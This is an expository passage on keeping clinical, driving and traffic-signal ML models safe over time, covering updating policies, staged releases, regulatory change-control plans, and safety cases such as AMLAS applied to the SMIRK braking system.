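Updating can also worsen a model's calibration when the event rate has not changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left calibration further from its target than no updating did. When the event rate drifted, the model without updates became steadily less well calibrated.

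These results favour updating a model when monitoring raises an alarm, as do two clinical studies. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked models for COVID-19 patients after every 500 new patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated them if predicted and observed risks differed by more than 3 percentage points on average. All the updating methods clearly improved calibration, and the researchers chose simple recalibration because it needs the fewest patients. However, 500 patients after a sudden change, 1,500 of the 2,000 patients used for the check would still predate it. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the monitoring led to one retraining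 and two recalibrations and kept the model well calibrated, while the original model overestimated the risk.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a similar policy on credit risk. Their model predicts which borrowers will default, using 1.35 million loans, so the results may not carry over to patients or traffic. The selective policy measures how far each year's loans differ from recent ones. It does nothing if the difference is small, recalibrates if the difference is moderate and calibration is poor, and retrains if the difference is large. The results cover loans issued from 2010 to 2018:

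| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Average yearly change in both | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that selective updating was the most stable policy and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. The evidence for stability is weak because they chose the policy's drift limits using the same nine years on which they tested it, and the confidence intervals overlap. Their measure of change also counts improvements as instability. On a version that counts only declines, yearly retraining did better, at 0.014 compared with 0.017 for selective updating.

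The cost figure is unclear too. A retraining counts as 5 points and a recalibration as 1, so one retraining and two recalibrations should total 7, not 12. The other 5 may be for the initial training, which was not counted for the model without updates. Selective updating had a lower total than yearly retraining, but yearly retraining ranked borrowers best and had the lowest calibration error. A hospital may well prefer better ranking and calibration to steadier performance.

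Continuous learning is the most extreme form of updating because it changes the model with every new label. It suits traffic forecasts best, because the correct answer arrives within minutes and a controller can limit the damage from a bad forecast. In triage, labels arrive late and partly reflect the model's own alarms. Continuous learning also leaves no fixed version to test, since the model keeps changing after it passes. A sensible compromise for triage is to recalibrate the model when a monitor raises an alarm and retrain it only when enough serious cases have accumulated.

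### Releasing the new version

A careful release of a triage model could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the new version and run regression tests, which check that it still handles cases the old version got right. The test set should include rare and dangerous cases, and every serious error found so far.
2. Compare the two versions in each subgroup named in the requirement, and list every patient for whom they disagree.
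3. Run the new version silently beside the old one on current patients. Nurses see only the old version's recommendations.
4. Release it in one department, then in a few hospitals, then everywhere.
5. Before the first stage, write down which results will lead to withdrawal and who decides. Keep the old version ready to run.

Testing many candidate models on the same patients makes the first step less reliable. In the earlier test with 59 high-acuity patients, a model that misses 5% of such patients has a 4.8% chance of passing. If a team tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA guidance therefore calls for sequestered test data, which developers cannot use while they build the model.

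Small losses can also add up unnoticed over successive updates. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates can lower sensitivity by ten points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". In the paper's simulations, it occurred regularly when approval policies did not control error rates, while two policies that did control them still approved most useful updates. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data stay the same throughout, and changing data are often the reason for the update. Comparing every version with the original release, as well as with the previous one, at least limits the total loss on the test set.

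The silent run is biased in favor of new versions that drop useful warnings. Suppose the old version flags a patient, who gets early treatment and recovers. If the new version also flagged him, that would be recorded as a false alarm, whereas a rating that would have sent him back to the waiting room would be recorded as correct. Senior clinicians can correct for this by reviewing the disagreements without knowing which version gave which rating. If the versions disagree on 4% of 200 daily arrivals, the clinicians have eight patients to review each day, which takes 40 minutes at five minutes each.

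A staged release reveals only faults that occur often enough during the stage. Suppose an update makes cars pass 1 in 200 stopped school buses. Operators need about 600 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the first stage has 150 cars that together meet ten stopped buses a day, it has to last 60 days. A stage run in July, when most schools are closed, would reveal almost nothing. Waymo's school-bus fault came to light only after the release had reached most of its fleet. Operators should set the length of a stage by the number of relevant encounters rather than days.

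Withdrawal criteria have to balance false alarms against delay. A hospital could withdraw the new version if it misses four or more of the first 30 high-acuity patients. A version that misses 5% of such patients would then be withdrawn 6% of the time, and one that misses 20% would be withdrawn 88% of the time. Returning to the old version may not be safe if the hospital replaced it because patients had changed, so in that case the hospital also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on either version.

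### How much old evidence the new version inherits

A fleet that has driven 30 million hours without a death has shown something about the software it ran, not about next month's release. The old record still counts for something if the new version is probably no worse. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version meets the limit on deaths per hour, and 90% confident that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the limit. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 10%, so

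P(new version meets the limit) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

More driving with the old version can reduce the 5% doubt about that version almost to zero, but the 10% doubt about the change remains, so the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed 90%. The actual confidence may be higher, because a new version that is slightly worse than a very safe old one can still meet the limit. Claiming higher confidence requires evidence of how much worse the new version could be.

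The guaranteed confidence also falls with each release. If engineers have 90% confidence that each update made nothing worse, the guarantee falls to 45% after five updates and to zero after ten. Keeping it at 85% after ten updates would require 99% confidence in each one. This is a strong argument for making small changes and for replaying the same scenes with the old and new versions.

In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao warn against using beliefs about the old version as the starting point for assessing the new one, even when the new one is certain to be better. In an invented example of this mistake, engineers believe there is an 80% chance that the old version causes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and a 20% chance that it causes 10⁻⁵. The limit is 10⁻⁷. If they apply these beliefs to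 the new version and it drives a million hours without a death, their confidence that it meets the limit rises above 99.99%, because software with a rate of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly have caused a death.

Now suppose the update improved the bad case from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is still twice the limit. Software this dangerous has an 82% chance of driving a million hours without a death, so the test hardly rules it out, and the correct confidence is only 83%. The remaining danger is harder to detect because the update made the software safer. The conservative Bayesian inference described earlier avoids this mistake.

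### What regulators allow without a new review

Manufacturers of medical software in the United States traditionally needed a new FDA submission for a significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets them obtain permission in advance. Congress authorised these plans, and a manufacturer with an approved device doesn't have to file a supplement for a change that follows its plan, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

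- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

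Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA, describes the update. Version 2 uses age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, and version 1 is used when lung capacity is missing. The study compared the versions on the same 300 patients, whose data the developers had kept out of training. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 identified 34. Specificity was 88.0% for version 2 and 86.6% for version 1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 passed by meeting the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and by being less than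 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure.

Comparing the update with the originally authorised version guards against bio-creep, where small losses accumulate over successive updates. But a margin of 10 points is wide, and the paper describes its subgroup results as exploratory. The patient records were collected between 2005 and 2018, so although the test shows that the update did no serious harm on older cases, it doesn't show that the update suits today's patients.

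The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the developer did not plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system that the developer defined in advance and documented. A hospital supplier could define a quarterly recalibration this way. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, and that medical device law has no directly equivalent concept. A maker of triage software may therefore have to judge the same update under two tests.

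UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs an audited system for recording which software each vehicle type has and checking whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to involve the approval authority before release. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation sets no accuracy requirement for learned components, so a retrained pedestrian detector could install correctly and still miss more pedestrians than the previous version. The rules on automated driving are meant to prevent that.

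### Faster repair or weaker review

Supporters of advance permission argue that waiting for review harms patients. In the earlier triage example, the miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, so each month of review means 18 extra missed patients. Wu and colleagues found that by mid-2023 manufacturers had reported retraining for only six of 416 FDA-authorised AI devices, and other updates, most often new functions, for 95. The researchers suspect that manufacturers earn more from new features than from maintaining old ones, and faster approval alone would not change that.

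Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026, as reported in Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices.

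Critics worry that the FDA judges an update before anyone has built it, and outsiders can check little of that judgement. Only 72% of the 43 plans publicly reported all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of changes. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint covering 34 devices, found that no public summary described continuous monitoring or drift limits that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but a hospital that sees only the summary cannot tell when its supplier will act, or whether a decline in performance it has noticed should already have led to an update.

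Neither side can yet show whether devices with plans harm fewer patients than devices without them. Until someone can, the case for advance permission is strongest for recalibration, because it changes few parameters, keeps patients in the same order of risk and is easy to reverse. The case is weaker for retraining, because the FDA would have to approve a method without seeing which patients the resulting model will miss. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring manufacturers to publish each update's test results and the conditions for withdrawing it before its wider release.

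## Keeping the safety argument up to date

An update, a new service area or a change in the patient population can make part of a safety case obsolete. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) ties a safety case to a specific application and operating environment. When the environment changes, someone has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

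### A safety case for the triage model

A safety case contains claims, evidence such as test results, arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims, and assumptions that the arguments rely on. Engineers usually draw it as a tree with the main claim at the top. A short one for the triage model might look like this, with invented test results:

- Claim 1: The model is acceptably safe for adults at this hospital. This holds if claims 2, 3 and 4 all hold.
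- Claim 2: Misses stay below 5% of high-acuity patients. In a test, the model missed 62 of 2,000, or 3.1%. The argument assumes that the patient mix resembles the test data.
- Claim 3: The hospital would probably notice within a month if the miss rate rose from 5% to 8%. The monitoring plan has an 80% chance of detecting this within 26 days.
- Claim 4: A senior doctor can take over from the model at any time. Staff rotas and drills support this.

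In the test, 30% of the high-acuity patients were 75 or older. The model missed 8% of them and 1% of the younger ones. If the share of older patients is s, the expected miss rate is

1% + 7% × s

This reaches 5% when s is 57%. But the two miss rates are estimates, and once s reaches 45%, the test no longer shows with 95% confidence that misses are below 5%. The hospital can therefore monitor whether the assumption holds by tracking this share against a threshold of 45%. In a month with 600 high-acuity patients, it can estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points, so a cautious hospital would act at 41%.

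Suppose a care home opens nearby and the share rises to 46%. The assumption no longer holds, so claim 2 loses its support, and so does claim 1, which depends on it. Claims 3 and 4 are unaffected. The model may well be within its limit, since the expected miss rate is 4.2%, but the hospital can no longer show this. Leaving all triage to nurses could do more harm, because the Californian nurses described earlier missed about a third of high-acuity patients. Instead, the senior doctor could rate everyone aged 75 or older until a new test is complete.

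The age indicator does not react to concept drift, so claim 2 also needs an indicator based on the measured miss rate.

Engineers can also estimate which claim most needs better evidence by assigning a confidence level to each part of the tree, as Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) describe in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*. If claims 2, 3 and 4 are independent and have confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 80%, confidence in claim 1 is 75%. Raising claim 4 to 90% increases confidence in claim 1 to 85%, while raising claim 2 to 99% increases it to only 78%. This hospital would therefore gain more from better staffing drills than from a larger test.

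### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. It has six stages, and each ends with a standard argument that the developer fills in with evidence. It does not cover the rest of the system, and it focuses on models that developers train on labelled data before release.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and publishes the software, data and safety case. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes if the model recognises a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear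 daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

1. *Scoping.* The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. It assumed that the requirements for the whole system were correct, since AMLAS leaves that to the safety case for the whole system.
2. *Requirements.* The team set limits on missed pedestrians and false detections. It took the target of 93% correct detections from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could meet it, so the target has no clear link to a tolerable rate of harm.
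3. *Data.* The team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight different pedestrians and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones. It used different pedestrians for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. *Learning.* On the internal test data, the model made false detections in 0.42% of images, over four times the limit. The safety cage reduced this to 0.012%.
5. *Verification.* Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images.
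6. *Deployment.* The complete system braked in all 25 scenes with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second, because the pedestrian had started only 20 metres away and was running towards the car.

The verification results show what the safety cage gained and cost:

| Share of images or sequences | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
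|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK does not meet its written requirement that at most 1% of the five-image sequences fail. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements, but their results table uses a limit of 3%.

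The safety cage also increased misses within 50 metres almost eighteenfold. About 92% of the additional misses involved one pedestrian, a male road worker who was not in the training data. The paper's tables imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of images at this range. SMIRK still meets the 7% limit because it applies to all pedestrians combined, but a separate limit for each pedestrian would have revealed the problem. Borg and colleagues single out children as the hardest group, yet SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. The cage was meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but it also rejected an unfamiliar person, which on a real country road could mean failing to brake for a road worker.

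The evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests, because the 208,884 images come from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenes and successive images of the same scene are very similar. The simulator also includes few of the ordinary objects that a real camera could mistake for people. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle and leave how to update its safety case to later research.

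### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. It leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which covers a draft of the standard, explains that a claim about perception needs at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate as evidence, but the manufacturer chooses the tests.

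The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a systematic way to collect possible violations of safety claims. An ordinary performance statistic describes how well a system works. A safety performance indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim, so a breach counts against that claim even if nobody has been hurt. The examples below use limits from earlier sections:

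| | Ordinary statistic | Breach of a safety indicator | Claim that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Average wait for remote advice | More than 5% of requests wait over a minute | Cars that need advice do not block traffic for long |
| Triage | AUROC | At least 5% of high-acuity patients missed | Misses stay below 5% |
| Traffic signals | Average vehicle delay | More than 1.4% of pedestrians wait over 90 seconds | Long waits cause at most one injury a year |

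In the San Francisco power cut, for example, an indicator for waiting times could have led Waymo to suspend its service earlier, but only if someone had been required to act when waiting times exceeded the set limit.

The safety argument also needs evidence that the indicator is accurate. For instance, if a hospital's outcome records stop arriving, the measured miss rate may stay at 3% while the real one climbs. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes a standard argument for using such indicators, because its authors knew of no published one.

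### Safety cases that update from live data

In a *dynamic safety case*, operational data change the argument or the confidence in it. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a way to build one. Engineers choose which parts of the case to connect to live data, and software keeps checking whether those parts are still valid. The system can use the result to return to a safe state.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses indicator readings to update confidence in each claim. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for a claim and s against it, a common formula is

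belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

After eight months without a breach, belief is 0.80 and uncertainty 0.20. If two months with breaches follow, belief falls to 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.17. A single probability would not show how much of the doubt comes from a lack of data and how much from bad results.

A simple count like this reacts too slowly to a sudden change. After 98 good days and two bad ones, belief is still 0.96, even if the bad days were yesterday and today. The operator can give old observations less weight or let a serious breach overturn the claim immediately.

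Another approach is to update probabilities using counts of events during operation, then recalculate the risk for the whole system. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest re-estimating the main quantities in their reliability model while the system is in use.

Live data can only test claims that are already in the safety argument. Waymo's cars had no rule to stop at deep water, so a dynamic safety case for that software might also have lacked a claim about stopping there. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy address this by listing possible challenges to the argument in advance and monitoring for each one, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*.

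*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) notes that aviation has long used safety performance indicators and hazard tracking in the field, and that existing safety case methods give limited guidance on using such measurements to update the safety argument. The subjective-logic paper demonstrates its updates on three scenarios, which help check the calculation but are not evidence that it prevents accidents.

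### Cars, hospitals and traffic signals

The UN rules for driverless cars require a safety case, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers confirmatory tests. The public can check some results of a developer's safety work, such as Waymo's crash counts, but not every claim behind it, such as a claim that Waymo has enough remote staff.

In England's health service, manufacturers follow the standard DCB0129 and organisations that use the software follow DCB0160, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and has to share its Clinical Safety Case Report with the hospital, including any safety measures it leaves to the hospital. The hospital then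 assesses its own risks. For example, if the manufacturer relies on a nurse reviewing every rating, the hospital has to check that it has enough nurses on a busy night.

This division suits triage well because patients and staffing differ between hospitals. But the current standards date from 2018 and do not define how a safety case should provide evidence about model drift, according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025). In 2025, 11 NHS England focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers found that the standards lacked rules for governing AI, monitoring after introduction needed strengthening and compliance checks were insufficient. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

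The strength of the legal duty is also unclear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that compliance is legally required, while the review describes a weaker duty to "have regard to" the standards. According to the review, future versions of the standards are expected to use stronger legal powers.

For traffic signals, a city could ask its supplier for a safety case with separate claims about conflicting greens, long waits and failed detectors. AMLAS would need some adaptation because many learned controllers use reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a version called AMLAS-RL, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The reward in reinforcement learning affects which situations the software tries, and therefore what data it learns from. A signal controller rewarded for each vehicle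 that crosses may learn early to favour the main road and then gain little experience of handling a long queue on a side street. The supplier would therefore have to justify the reward and the training data together.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of safety cases is confirmation bias: a developer who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this and other criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty expressing uncertainty. Richard Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, adds that developers may write the case after finishing the design, or treat it as paperwork. Such a case is unlikely to change the design.

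One reply is to look for hazards first. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) builds the argument from earlier analyses of how the system could cause harm. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and recommends searching systematically for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false. It also describes a *counter-case*, which is an argument that the system is unsafe. For the triage model, a counter-case could be that a translation app records complaints badly and that nobody would notice, because the hospital doesn't record patients' languages. The developer would have to answer with evidence or change the system.

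Independent reviewers can also resist confirmation bias, but *Assurance 2.0* points out that they usually join late in the process. The SMIRK team held formal inspections of its requirements and data specifications before final testing. Reviewers found two missing requirements, to recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance. But all the reviewers came from organisations taking part in the project, so they were not fully independent.

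Critics also object that outsiders rarely see the evidence. Developers have a reason to keep it private, since a published weakness could count against them in court. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project removed most traces of who had contributed what. Even so, anyone can work out the problem with the road worker from the paper's published tables, which would be impossible from the overall result alone.

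A third criticism is that nobody revises the safety case after approval. Indicators help only if someone acts when one is breached, so the safety case should state who must respond, how soon, and what the system may do in the meantime. An expiry date forces a review even when no indicator has been breached. Public reports of breaches would make it harder for an operator to ignore them.

### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

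There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce harm. NHS England says its standards help identify and reduce clinical risks, but it publishes those standards itself, and its review does not compare patient harm with and without them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* collects the views of professionals, who can explain how a safety case affects their work but not how many accidents it prevents.

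SMIRK provides modest evidence that the work behind a safety case can improve a design. Besides the two missing requirements, the team found that the safety cage was unreliable at close range and switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. But the team might also have found these problems through ordinary testing and review.

A controlled experiment could compare safety cases with testing before release. Researchers could plant the same hazards in several copies of a design, ask some teams to write a safety case and others to spend the same time on testing, and count the hazards each group finds. To learn whether live indicators help after release, researchers could introduce them at randomly chosen hospitals and compare how many seriously ill patients hospitals with and without them miss before correcting a failing model.
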